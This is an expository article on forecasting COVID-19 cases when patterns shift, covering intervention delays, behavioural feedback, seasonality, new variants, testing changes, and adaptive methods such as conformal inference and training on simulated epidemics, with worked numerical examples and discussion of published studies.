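*C* is the number of contacts an infected person has while infectious, and *P* is the chance that the virus passes to a susceptible person in one contact. *S* is the share of contacts who are susceptible. *F* is a seasonal factor, above 1 in months when the virus spreads more easily. With 12 contacts, a 20% chance of infection, half the contacts susceptible and a neutral season, *R* is 12 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.2.

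*R* would fall to 0.9 if people had a quarter fewer contacts, if masks cut *P* from 20% to 15%, or if a large wave left 37.5% of contacts susceptible instead of 50%. These changes last for different lengths of time, but at first they affect case counts in the same way.

*Intensity and lag-time of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Montcho, Klingler and colleagues, 2023) explains why it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed to a change, even a past one. Governments introduce several measures close together, and these take effect only after a delay. Variants, vaccination and the season also change in the meantime.

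### The delay before a policy shows

A lockdown that starts today prevents infections that would have entered the case count days or weeks from now. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* (Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues, 2020) estimated a median of 11.4 days from infection to report in Germany. People also took about three days to change their behavior fully, so a policy took about two weeks to show in the counts. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility* reported an average delay of 16 days from exposure to notification in Spain's first wave, and the delay grew as the epidemic approached its peak.

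Testing random samples of people avoids most of the reporting delay. *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England's roadmap out of lockdown* uses such a survey from 2021 and finds that *R* changed about 8 days after the rules did.

In weekly forecasting, the delay before an intervention affects case counts matters as much as the size of its effect. For example, a place might have 10,000 weekly cases and a weekly growth factor of 1.5 when a lockdown immediately lowers the factor for new infections to 0.8. With a two-week delay, weekly counts rise to 15,000 and 22,500, then fall to 18,000 and 14,400. A forecast that ignores the lockdown is right for two weeks but then far too high, reaching about 50,600 in the fourth week. A forecast that applies the effect immediately is too low from the first week and predicts about 4,100 for the fourth.

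*R* can also fall after restrictions are relaxed. In the English survey, it rose from 0.76 to 1.39 after the first step out of lockdown, when schools reopened in March 2021, but fell to 0.39 after the next relaxation at the end of that month. The Easter school holidays began at about the same time, which may explain the fall.

### Germany in March 2020

Dehning and colleagues tried to date the changes in how fast COVID-19 spread during Germany's first wave. In their model, infected people infect others at a daily rate λ and recover at a daily rate μ, so early in an epidemic infections grow by about λ − μ a day. They let λ change up to three times. From case counts up to 21 April, they estimated that the changes began around 7, 16 and 24 March, and that daily growth fell from 30% to 12%, then to 2%, and then to −3%.

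Germany canceled large events around 9 March, closed schools and many shops on 16 March, and banned most contacts on 23 March. Dehning and colleagues concluded that it took all three steps to stop exponential growth.

The dates match well partly because the researchers built them into the model. Before fitting, they centered the three changes on 9, 16 and 23 March, with a standard deviation of three days for the first and one day for the others. Wider ranges gave consistent results. The data clearly ruled out fewer than two changes but barely favored three over two.

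The main objection to Dehning and colleagues' analysis is that it used counts by report date, and the delay before a report varied. In *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany*, Küchenhoff, Günther and colleagues (2021) used the dates when people fell ill, estimated the 28% that were missing, and worked back to the likely dates of infection. They did not give their model the dates when the policies began. In their results, infections grew by 32% a day until 5 March and by about 10% a day until 10 March, so growth ended before the schools closed. Infections then fell by 2% a day until 27 March and by 6% a day after that.

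Wieland (2020) found much the same in *Change points in the spread of COVID-19*. Infections grew by 23% a day until 8 March and then declined by 1.3% a day. Both papers mention voluntary caution and the early limits on events as possible reasons. Küchenhoff and colleagues add Chancellor Merkel's appeal of 11 March, the news from Bergamo and the move to working from home. They do not think anyone can measure each policy's effect separately.

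Dehning and colleagues replied in *Model-based and model-free characterization of epidemic outbreaks* that new infections can fall temporarily even if *R* stays above 1. Suppose 1,000 infectious people infect 400 others a day and 13% of them recover daily. If the spreading rate λ halves overnight from 0.4 to 0.2, new infections drop to about 250 the next day. They then grow by 7% a day and return to 400 after about a week. Calculating *R* from the ratio of recent counts would give a value below 1 during the drop.

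They also refitted their model to the dates when people fell ill. In the new fit, growth fell to about zero after the second change, but only the third brought a clear decline, so they kept their conclusion. They conceded that comparing models this way picks the most plausible explanation without proving causation. Küchenhoff and colleagues took the refit as evidence that *R* had fallen earlier than first reported.

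All the analyses agree that the largest slowdown came in the first ten days of March, but they disagree about the following two weeks. Dehning and colleagues initially estimated daily growth at 12% until about 16 March and 2% until about the 24th, while the other two papers found a decline of 1% to 2% a day throughout. A change in testing could explain part of the smaller gap between these estimates after the 16th. Küchenhoff and colleagues cite an estimate that the share of infections detected halved between 2 March and 12 April. In mid-March, that would have lowered daily case growth by roughly 1.5 percentage points, so infections may have been almost flat when detected infections were falling by 2% a day. Wieland argues that testing had the opposite effect, because weekly tests rose from 127,457 to 348,619 in the week the schools closed, which should have turned up more cases. The case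 data are too weak to establish whether the contact ban was needed to end growth.

Forecasters would have needed an answer much sooner. On 28 March, three weeks after the first change, Dehning and colleagues had enough data to estimate that change but not the later ones. They could include the later changes in their model only by assuming what effect policies already in force would have.

### People react without being told to

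Orders explain only part of the change in contacts. *Community Risk, Mobility Patterns, and COVID-19 Hospitalization Risk in Texas* describes a marked fall in people's movements soon after the state reported its first case on 4 March 2020, well before the stay-at-home order. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) found that visits to US businesses also began to drop before the orders. The decline was closely tied to the number of COVID-19 deaths in the county, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only modestly.

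Such reactions create a loop in which rising cases make people more careful, their caution lowers later cases, and lower cases make them less careful. *SL-BiLEM* (2026) describes a model built around this loop. The paper argues that relationships learned from earlier data fail when a government announces restrictions, just when accurate forecasts matter most.

How strongly people react to reported cases also changes over time. In Tokyo, people reduced their travel less in response after September 2020 than before, and the city's second voluntary lockdown was less effective than the first, according to *Influence of trip distance and population density on intra-city mobility patterns*. A model fitted to the first wave would have overestimated how much people cut their travel in later waves.

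Phone data on movement miss some of what people do. In *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility*, Omori, Ito and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to daily cases from seven places in 2020. They split *R* into the effects of policy, voluntary behavior, humidity and the number of susceptible people. The effect of voluntary behavior grew with the logarithm of reported cases, so a rise from 100 to 1,000 added as much caution as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. This effect weakened as people got used to the risk.

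This model fitted all seven series better than one driven by phone data. People's movements went back toward normal during the year while the estimated effect of their caution stayed strong, perhaps because they wore masks or kept their distance when they went out. But Omori and colleagues inferred the behavioral effect from the case counts themselves and assumed that the share of infections reported was constant, so a change in testing could look like a change in behavior. Their result is also about fitting past waves, which is easier than forecasting new ones.

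Surveys do not always measure behaviour accurately. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in Kenya in which 12% of people reported not wearing a mask, while direct observation found that nearly 90% did not.

Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, show that behavior is hard to infer from the epidemic curve alone. They simulated epidemics in which people weighed the risk of infection against the burden of keeping their distance, then tried to recover the four numbers that described those incentives. The model fitted the simulated infections about equally well in every scenario. But the typical errors in the four numbers added up to 0.11 or less when the epidemic came in repeated waves, and to between 3.0 and 3.6 when it had a single peak. The true values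 added up to less than 5, ignoring signs. A single wave can therefore be consistent with very different predictions of how people will react to the next one.

Even so, a rough account of behavior may be better than none, at least for long-range forecasts. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) compared the models that supplied CDC with projections of US deaths. Models that projected how people would respond to the epidemic tended to be more accurate at long range, but the models also differed in other ways that could explain this.

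### When the forecast changes the outcome

People can also react to published forecasts. Lopez and colleagues note that US government web pages carried the Hub's case forecasts, and that others had recommended using them to guide personal decisions about risk. The best-known case involves longer-term projections from an Imperial College London model, which *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021) argues may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behavior.

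Economists discussed the problem of people reacting to forecasts long before the pandemic. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the idea, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern thought it invalidated economic forecasting. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in one paper and Herbert Simon in another answered that a forecaster could in principle find a prediction that comes true after people have reacted to it.

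Suppose cases would reach 30,000 in four weeks if nobody published a forecast, and every 1,000 cases in a published forecast lead people to prevent 500. A forecast of 30,000 would then result in 15,000 cases, while a forecast of 20,000 would be correct.

That solution may not exist when the reaction is all or nothing. Suppose the government imposes a lockdown whenever the forecast exceeds 25,000, and cases reach 10,000 with a lockdown and 30,000 without one. Any forecast above 25,000 is then too high and any other forecast is too low, so no single number is right. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use a simplified version of this example and propose publishing two forecasts, one for each decision. Both can be correct if the forecast affects cases only through the decision. But only one can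 be checked afterwards, and they prove that the usual scores may then no longer reward an honest forecast.

People's reactions to a forecast can hardly affect the next week's case count, because cases are reported with a delay and most of the people who will be counted have already caught the virus when the forecast comes out. Their reactions could affect counts three or four weeks ahead. How much the Hub's forecasts changed behavior is unknown, and the effect would be difficult to separate from the reaction to the case counts that appeared alongside them.

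### Seasons

The United States had a COVID-19 wave every summer from 2020 to 2025, as well as winter waves of very different sizes. The summer waves peaked as early as July (2020 and 2022) and as late as around 1 September (2021, 2023 and 2025). Most winter peaks from 2021 to 2025 came in January. AAMC's *What you need to know about the 2026 COVID late-summer surge* describes another late-summer wave, with far fewer hospitalizations and deaths thanks to immunity and new treatments. By 1 December 2026, hospital admissions were rising again.

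COVID-19 waves seem to follow a seasonal pattern with two peaks a year, and there are plausible reasons for this. People spend more time indoors in cold weather and in extreme heat, schools close and reopen, and dry winter air may help the virus survive. New variants also drove many of these waves. Delta spread in the summer of 2021, Omicron the following winter, and its descendant BA.5 in the summer of 2022.

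Suppose growth in each winter wave depends on a seasonal effect, which is the same every year, and on the advantage of that winter's new variant, which varies. Five winters then provide five observed growth rates from which to estimate six unknowns, the seasonal effect and five variant advantages. A sixth winter adds one observation and one more unknown, so the two effects still can't be separated. Data from thousands of counties don't solve this, because the counties all had much the same variants in much the same months.

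Genetic sequencing helps a little to separate the effect of a new variant from that of the season. Two variants in the same town in the same week face the same weather, so the difference in their growth shows the new one's advantage. Immunity still complicates comparisons between years, since a large summer wave leaves fewer susceptible people for the winter. Waning immunity and a new variant every six months or so could produce two waves a year even if the weather had little effect.

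Omori and colleagues avoided the effects of variants by ending their study period before Alpha became widespread, but this left them with less than a year of data. Their model included a fixed effect of humidity, which raised *R* by a factor of 1.3 as the air became drier in Hong Kong and Qatar in late 2020. The model therefore predicted exponential growth, but cases held steady or declined. The researchers suggest that contact tracing and quarantine prevented the wave. A seasonal effect weaker than they assumed could also explain the result.

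If each infection leads to the next after exactly five days, overestimating *R* by a factor of 1.3 makes the weekly growth factor about 1.44 times too high. After four weeks, the forecast is more than four times the true count.

### A new variant inside a falling total

A new variant can start a wave while total cases are still falling. In a hypothetical example, an old variant causes 10,000 cases in the first week and a new one causes 200. The old variant's cases then fall by 20% each week, while the new variant's cases double. Total cases fall for three weeks before they start to rise.

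| Week | Old variant | New variant | Total | Growth factor of the total | New variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 200 | 10,200 | – | 2% |
| 1 | 8,000 | 400 | 8,400 | 0.82 | 5% |
| 2 | 6,400 | 800 | 7,200 | 0.86 | 11% |
| 3 | 5,120 | 1,600 | 6,720 | 0.93 | 24% |
| 4 | 4,100 | 3,200 | 7,300 | 1.09 | 44% |
| 5 | 3,280 | 6,400 | 9,680 | 1.33 | 66% |
| 6 | 2,620 | 12,800 | 15,420 | 1.59 | 83% |

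At the end of week 3, the total has fallen three times in a row. Extending the latest growth factor of 0.93 for three more weeks gives about 5,500 cases, and repeating the latest count gives 6,720. The actual count in week 6 is about 15,400, even though neither variant's growth rate has changed.

The growth factor for total cases is the average of the two variants' growth factors, weighted by their shares. If the new variant's share is *p*, next week's factor is 0.8 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p*, or 0.8 + 1.2*p*. This exceeds 1 once *p* is above one sixth, which happens between weeks 2 and 3. The slowing decline in the table can be an early sign of this shift, but a decline can also slow when a wave is fading out.

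Sequencing gives an earlier but very uncertain warning. Suppose laboratories sequence 500 cases a week and take two weeks to report. At the end of week 3, the forecaster has results for weeks 0 and 1, with about 10 and 24 samples of the new variant. The estimated ratio of new to old grows by a factor of about 2.5 in a week, which matches the true value, but with so few samples the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 5.3. At the lower end, new-variant cases are shrinking slightly, because old-variant cases are multiplying by 0.8 each week and 0.8 × 1.2 is 0.96. At the upper end, new-variant cases more than quadruple every week.

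Early growth doesn't show why the new variant is spreading. With five days between infections, its *R* is about 1.9 times the old variant's. It may pass more easily in each contact, which raises *P*, or it may infect people who are immune to the old variant, so that 77% of contacts are susceptible instead of 40%. In that case, its advantage would be smaller in a place where few people already had any immunity, and a growth rate from another country could be misleading. Cases also can't keep doubling for long, because infections leave fewer people susceptible and rising cases make others careful.

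### When testing changes

Measurement has also changed with the course of the epidemic. During a surge, laboratories can reach the limit of how many samples they can process. Reported cases then grow only as much as the share of positive samples rises, so a doubling of infections may produce much less than a doubling of cases. When capacity expands, cases can rise while infections stay level.

Reported case counts leave out people who test only at home. If the share of infected people who take a laboratory test falls from 30% to 20%, reported cases fall by a third even if infections stay the same. The US government began mailing free home tests to households in January 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave, so the share of infections reported was probably falling in the same weeks as infections themselves. England stopped offering free tests to most people on 1 April 2022.

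A change in the case definition can change the count overnight, as it did in Hubei in February 2020. England began to include reinfections in its headline case counts on 31 January 2022, when Omicron was reinfecting many people. A model fitted across such a change will count the added cases as growth unless the agency also recalculates the earlier weeks.

When reporting stops being mandatory, the sites that continue may differ from those that stop. Suppose 100 hospitals each report 10 admissions a week, and then 30 stop reporting. The total falls from 1,000 to 700, and an analyst can correct for this by dividing by the share still reporting. If those 30 were large hospitals with 20 admissions each, the same correction would give 1,000 when the true total was 1,300.

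Memon and colleagues note more generally that policy affects how cases are measured as well as the epidemic itself. A government worried about rising cases may close restaurants and open testing sites in the same week. The new sites raise reported cases almost at once, while the closures lower infections later, so the policy can look harmful at first.

### Telling fewer infections from fewer tests

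No single series settles the question, but several respond differently to the two causes.

| Series | If infections fall | If only testing falls | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests that are positive | Falls | Steady, or rises if mainly sick people still get tests | A change in who gets tested |
| Hospital admissions | Fall after some days | Little change | A milder variant, new immunity, a change in hospital testing |
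| Deaths | Fall after some weeks | Little change | Long delays, better treatment, vaccination |
| Virus in wastewater | Falls | No change | Rain, or a variant that people shed in different amounts |
| Tests of a random sample | Positive share falls | No change | Small samples, high cost |

Suppose cases drop from 10,000 to 8,000 in a week. If laboratories ran 100,000 tests in both weeks, the share of positive tests fell from 10% to 8%, which suggests fewer infections. If they ran only 60,000 in the second week, the share rose to 13%, and infections may well have grown. But the higher share could also mean that healthy people stopped getting tested, so the forecaster would want to check hospital admissions too.

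In the Spanish analysis of 2020, *R* estimated from reported cases seemed to begin falling before people reduced their movements. When the researchers used hospital admissions and deaths instead, most of that early decline in their model came from a drop in the share of infections reported, and *R* and movement fell together. Both still began to fall before the lockdown, and the researchers estimate that this early reduction prevented over 30% of the hospital admissions and deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

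Hong and colleagues used hospital data to avoid most of the problem with testing. They estimated infections by dividing hospitalizations by the share of infected people who need a hospital, then shifting the result back by the usual delay between infection and hospitalization. If that share is 3%, 300 patients imply 10,000 infections. If a milder variant halves that share, the same 300 patients imply 20,000. The method assumes that severity stays the same, but severity changed when Omicron replaced Delta.

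### What can be known in advance

Forecasters know the dates of some changes months ahead. Public holidays and school terms are on the calendar, and governments usually announce when a restriction, a free testing program or a reporting requirement will end. Earlier years give some idea of the size of a holiday's effect, although reporting gaps distort the counts in the same weeks. A new policy may have no precedent, and even if it has one, compliance may differ from last time.

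Other changes become visible only after they begin. A forecaster can learn of a new variant while it still causes a small percentage of cases, as in the example, if laboratories sequence enough samples and report them quickly. A voluntary change in behavior may appear in movement data within days, but its effect on infections takes longer to measure. Either change has usually been under way for two weeks or more by the time it shows clearly in the case counts.

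Some shifts cannot be predicted from past case counts, such as those caused by a variant that has not yet emerged or a reporting failure that has not yet happened. Past counts can show only how often such surprises have occurred and how large they were, which justifies wider prediction intervals but not a different median.

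## Methods that adapt to a shift

Any method that learns from its own forecast errors has to work with a delay. A team that submitted a four-week forecast on Monday, 8 February 2021, could not score it until the count for the week ending 6 March came out. By then, the team had submitted three more four-week forecasts.

### When the errors arrive

Errors in forecasts made before a shift give some early warning of it. Suppose cases have been steady at 10,000 a week, a team forecasts 10,000 at every horizon, and growth then jumps to 20% a week. A week later the count is 12,000, so the four-week forecast due that week is 17% too low. The four-week forecasts due over the next three weeks are 31%, 42% and 52% too low. The team therefore notices a problem after one week, but the error takes four weeks to reach its full size.

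Finding out whether a fix works takes longer. If the team changes its model after the first miss, it must wait four weeks to score the new model's first four-week forecast. By then the wave may be close to its peak, and the fix may soon cause new errors, as happened with the Hub's trained ensembles.

A team can score its one-week forecasts sooner than its longer ones and use the errors to adjust the longer forecasts. But a one-week error shows only that growth has changed, and a four-week forecast also depends on how long the change lasts.

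Revisions make the delay worse. Even a forecast that matches the final count looks too high when scored against an incomplete first release. A method that reacts to this error will lower its next forecasts, adjusting to the health department's reporting delay instead of the course of the epidemic. Waiting for the final count avoids this but delays the correction by weeks. Scoring against a nowcast shortens the wait but brings the nowcast's own errors into the correction.

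### How much of the past to use

The simplest way to adapt to a shift is to rely less on old data. A model can use a rolling window, which keeps only the last few weeks of data and drops the oldest week whenever a new one arrives. Or it can keep all the data and give older weeks less weight.

Suppose a forecaster estimates weekly growth by averaging past values. Chance and uneven reporting give each value an error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Growth has been 20% a week for months and then changes to −10%. The table shows the average estimate from a short window, a long window, and a weighted average in which each value counts half as much as the next week's.

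| | 4-week window | 16-week window | Weights halving every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 1 week after the change | 12.5% | 18.1% | 5.0% |
| 2 weeks after | 5.0% | 16.3% | −2.5% |
| 4 weeks after | −10.0% | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 8 weeks after | −10.0% | 5.0% | −9.9% |
| Typical error from noise | 5 points | 2.5 points | 5.8 points |

The long window still indicates growth eight weeks after cases began to fall. But in a stable period its estimates are twice as precise as the short window's, and errors in the growth rate compound over the forecast. If cases are flat, overestimating weekly growth by 5 percentage points makes a four-week forecast about 22% too high, while overestimating it by 2.5 points makes the forecast about 10% too high.

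The best length for the training window depends on how often the pattern shifts, which nobody knows in advance. A short window also discards the last wave, which may contain the only turning point in the training data. Some methods therefore select past data by how closely they resemble current data instead of by age.

### Correcting intervals from past errors

A team that can't predict the next turn in case counts can still try to make its prediction intervals wide enough to cover it. Conformal inference, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, sets the width from a model's past errors without assuming why the model was wrong.

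A forecaster can use the sizes of the errors in 19 past forecasts to set an interval around the next forecast. If the next error comes from the same process, its size is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. An interval that extends above and below the forecast by the size of the largest past error will therefore contain the count with 95% probability.

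For a model that already gives intervals, the error can be the distance from the count to the nearest end of the interval, counted as negative if the count fell inside. Suppose 95% of past counts were at most 2,000 cases outside a state's intervals. The method then widens each new interval by 2,000 cases at both ends, so 8,000 to 18,000 cases becomes 6,000 to 20,000. If the model's past intervals were too wide, the correction is negative and the new interval shrinks.

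All this requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Epidemic forecast errors break this condition in every wave, because they are small for months and then large for several weeks in a row.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the condition. Their method keeps a running miss rate α<sub>*t*</sub>, which determines how wide the next interval is, and updates it after every outcome:

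α<sub>*t*+1</sub> = α<sub>*t*</sub> + γ × (α − miss<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and miss<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the count fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, one miss lowers the rate from 5% to 5% − 0.01 × 95%, or 4.05%. The next interval is therefore a 95.95% interval based on the model's past errors. Each week the count falls inside the interval raises the rate by 0.05 percentage points, so 19 such weeks undo one miss. This number depends only on the target, not on the step size.

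After five misses in a row, the rate is 0.25%. A sixth takes it below zero, and the method then gives an infinite interval. With 50 past errors on record, any rate below 2% selects the largest of them, so after the fourth miss, lowering the rate further doesn't widen the interval until the sixth miss makes it infinite.

The step size again requires a choice between fast and slow adaptation. Gibbs and Candès derive an error bound that is smallest when the step is proportional to the square root of the size of the shifts, so the step that minimizes the bound doubles when the shifts are four times as large. They also tried replacing the latest outcome in the formula with a weighted average of all outcomes, with each counting 5% less than the one after it. This made the miss rate smoother but otherwise hardly changed the results.

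### What the long-run guarantee leaves open

The method comes with a proof that the share of misses approaches the target whatever the data do. The idea is simple. The running rate can never move far below 0 or above 1, because an infinite interval cannot miss and an empty one cannot cover. Over a long period, the downward steps from misses must therefore nearly balance the upward steps from covered weeks. After *T* forecasts, with a starting rate of α₁, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

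(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*T*γ)

With a starting rate of 5% and a step of 0.01, this limit is 96/*T*. After a year of weekly forecasts it is about 1.8, which is uninformative because a share always lies between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing a miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target takes 1,920 weeks, or about 37 years. A step of 0.1 shortens this to about four years, but a single miss then makes the next interval infinite. These guarantees cover the worst case, and the method usually does better. Gibbs and Candès showed its strengths on daily stock prices, where a few years provide over a thousand outcomes.

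The guarantee also covers only the average miss rate. A method that misses five times in 100 weeks meets its 5% target even if the misses come in the five weeks when cases rise fastest. A method could also meet the target by giving an infinite interval in 19 of every 20 weeks and an empty one in the other.

Other researchers raised a milder form of this objection, that the method might reach its target only by overcorrecting in one direction and then the other. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, tested this on stock data with an improved version of the method. Overcorrection would make intervals cover too often when the running rate was low and too seldom when it was high, but coverage was close to the 90% target at nearly all rates.

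The improved version also removes the need to pick a step size. It runs eight copies of the original method side by side, with steps from 0.001 to 0.128, and gives more weight to the copies that have done well recently. In a simulation where the shifts suddenly became 20 times as large and later shrank, a rival method that counted all past performance equally was slow to increase its step and never reduced it afterwards. Gibbs and Candès applied their version to one-week forecasts of COVID-19 cases in US counties and report that it adapted well. At that horizon, though, feedback arrives after one week instead of four.

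*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) addresses a related problem, which is that many of the recorded errors after a shift come from an outdated model. The newer method therefore also revises its past predictions as data come in. In two simulations with a 90% target, its coverage was 90.5% and 90.3%. The alternatives covered between 91% and 96% with wider intervals, and their coverage recovered more slowly after the shift. However, the shift came at step 251, and a weekly forecaster would need almost five years to collect that many outcomes.

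### California's winter wave

In the best-known test on COVID-19, *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) corrected the Forecast Hub ensemble's four-week forecasts of deaths in California from late 2020 to late 2022. Its method is based on the controllers that keep a machine at a set temperature or speed.

One part of the method moves the edge of the interval directly, in deaths instead of percentages. The edge moves outward after a miss and slightly inward after a covered week, which avoids the jump to an infinite interval. Another part adds up all past misses and makes larger corrections as they accumulate. These two parts only react to past results, while the third, a separate regression called a scorecaster, tries to predict the ensemble's next error from its three latest errors and the three latest counts of cases and deaths in all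 50 states. The method corrects the upper and lower ends separately, so it can move an interval upward as well as widen it.

| 80% intervals for deaths in California | Hub ensemble | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave | 8 | 3 |
| Longest run of misses | 6 | 2 |
| Coverage over the whole period | 82% | 86% |
| Average width | 625 deaths | 858 deaths |

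The ensemble's average coverage over the two years was already slightly above its 80% target, so nobody checking only the average would have seen a need for correction. The improvement came during the winter wave, when the ensemble kept predicting too few deaths. Gains were similar in New York and Texas.

The corrected intervals were also 37% wider on average, and the median width rose by about as much, so planners got better coverage in winter but less precise forecasts in ordinary weeks. Angelopoulos and colleagues report coverage and width but no weighted interval score, which would have shown whether the better coverage outweighed the extra width. Widening every interval by a third might have prevented some of the same misses.

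Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the success to the other states, since most had their winter wave at about the same time and the ensemble made similar mistakes in all of them. This helps to distinguish a systematic error from bad luck in one state. Using other states doesn't remove the delay, because errors in four-week forecasts became known four weeks late everywhere. The paper does not mention data versions, although states sometimes added deaths in large batches months later. The target was deaths, which follow cases, so case counts provided an early signal. A scorecaster for case forecasts would have no comparable signal, and Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that a scorecaster can make coverage less stable when the errors have no predictable pattern.

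### Simulated outbreaks

Wider intervals contain the true count more often, but they do not show whether cases will rise or fall. A model needs examples of how outbreaks change direction to predict that, and a new disease has none. Two studies from Los Alamos National Laboratory used simulated outbreaks instead.

Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, adapted an old technique from weather forecasting. The technique searches the historical record for stretches that resemble the latest weeks and bases its forecast on what followed them. They replaced the historical record with a library of epidemics simulated by a simple compartmental model. The basic reproduction numbers, which apply when everyone is susceptible, ranged from about 1.1 to 19.2. They joined several outbreaks into series with more than one wave, rescaled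 them and added noise.

The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Take the last five weekly counts and calculate the changes from week to week.
2. Compare them with the changes in each of 18,387 simulated stretches.
3. Keep the 4,422 closest matches.
4. For each of the next four weeks, use the median of what happened in those matches.

The method keeps nearly a quarter of the library, so the forecast averages many outbreaks rather than copying one similar outbreak. Murph and colleagues chose these numbers by testing on additional simulated epidemics, without using COVID-19 data.

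The simulated matches provide only the central forecast. For the intervals, the method assumes that counts vary around the forecast μ with a variance of μ + μ²/*r*. It estimates *r* from its recent errors, separately for each horizon. With μ = 10,000 and *r* = 20, the standard deviation is about 2,240 cases. The intervals can therefore adapt to a shift, but with the same delay as any other correction based on past errors.

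Murph and colleagues tested the method on state case counts from August 2020 to March 2023, using the data version available on each forecast date. When compared with each Hub model on the forecasts both had made, the method had a better WIS than about 76% of 54 models and a smaller average error than about 78% of 57. Many Hub models did worse than the baseline, so outperforming most of them is less impressive than it sounds. But the method also beat at least half of the ten strongest models at every cutoff date after October 2020. It ranked lower before then because it failed to predict a dip in cases. Its coverage was close to the stated levels, though somewhat low for intervals of 80% and above.

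Murph and colleagues do not claim that their model is better than those of the teams that forecast during the pandemic. They had more time than those teams, and they knew how accurate their method was on real data while they were developing it. Even so, this is one of the fairer tests on past data, because it used archived data versions and a forecasting rule fitted to simulations.

Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, trained neural networks on simulated epidemics. Their simulator models individual people and a mutating virus, so new variants can cause new waves. They trained the same type of network on four sets of data: real series for other respiratory diseases from before 2020, simulated total cases, simulated cases of single variants, and all three combined. Each network takes the last 20 weeks of data as input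 and predicts the next four. None of the networks was trained on COVID-19 data.

The test covered weekly cases in US states and Puerto Rico from June 2020 to December 2022. Networks trained on simulations beat the one trained on real diseases, and the one trained on all the data did best, with a relative WIS of 0.63 when it also received information about variants. The network trained only on real diseases, without variant information, had the worst relative WIS, 0.769.

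The networks trained on simulations had about 9 million training examples, against 2 million for those trained on real data. When Osthus and colleagues retrained the networks on equal amounts, the ones trained on simulations generally still forecast better. They then built a program to tell simulated series from real ones and gave it the COVID-19 series. It classified over 90% of these as simulated. Apparently, COVID-19 behaved so differently from the familiar respiratory diseases that moving from them to COVID-19 was itself a large pattern shift, and training on simulations made that shift smaller.

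Between July 2020 and December 2021, four of the eight combinations of training and input data had a lower relative WIS than the Hub ensemble's 0.81. These scores aren't directly comparable, though, because the networks had the advantage of using case counts as they stood in September 2023, while the ensemble's members had only the data available at the time. Osthus and colleagues acknowledge this and add that knowledge of COVID-19 may have influenced the simulator, which they completed after the pandemic. The comparison between simulated and real training data is more reliable, since all the networks started from the same corrected counts.

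### Forecasting each variant separately

Total cases can fall while one variant is growing, so forecasting each variant separately and adding up the results seems natural. Osthus and colleagues multiplied each week's cases by each variant's share of the sequenced samples to get a series for each variant. They forecast each series, drew 100,000 random values from the forecasts and added them across variants to get a distribution for the total.

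Adding variant data improved all four networks, but almost all of the gain unexpectedly came just before and during falls in cases. At the peak of the first Omicron wave in New Mexico, for example, the networks with variant data predicted a steep drop, while those with only total cases predicted a level or slightly falling count. Before and during rises, the two did about equally well, though the networks without variant data tended to have a slightly lower average error. Variant data may have helped less during rises because a new variant's series begins with a few tiny, noisy counts, which give the network little information.

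The test also gave the variant data an unfair advantage. Osthus and colleagues ignored the time laboratories need to sequence samples and publish the results, and they acknowledge that nobody could have made these variant forecasts in real time. The corrected case counts helped all the networks, but early access to sequences helped only half of them, so the size of the gain from variant data is also uncertain.

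Since October 2024, the US Variant Nowcast Hub has collected weekly estimates of each variant's share in every state, which modelers make from the sequences available at the time. The estimates cover the period from 31 days before the submission date to 10 days after. Teams estimate the shares of up to nine clades, which are named groups of related viruses, and one category for the rest.

Most of the models use a form of logistic regression, in which the ratio between two variants' shares grows by a constant factor, as in the earlier example of a new variant spreading while total cases fell.

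Even a correct forecast of each variant's share is not enough to forecast cases, because the same change in shares can come from different trends in case counts. In that example, the ratio grew by a factor of 2.5 a week because the new variant doubled while the old one fell by 20%. It would grow just as fast if the new variant stayed level while the old one fell by 60%. Starting from week 3, the total three weeks later would be about 15,400 cases in the first situation and 1,900 in the second. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to combine the shares with the trend in total cases, which is subject to all the problems of reporting.

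*Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* evaluates the submissions up to June 2025. The reference model pooled all US sequences from a 50-day period and gave every state the same estimate. Outside California, no model had better central estimates than the reference, although one from the University of Massachusetts was nearly as good. Two models that covered only California, and used more sequences and more recent ones from the state's own laboratories, were 1% to 2% better than the reference.

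Like a longer window, pooling states reduces noise but hides local changes. Pooling did so well because most states had very few sequences. California supplied 9,220 between September 2024 and mid-June 2025, while Idaho, Maine and Nebraska supplied one each.

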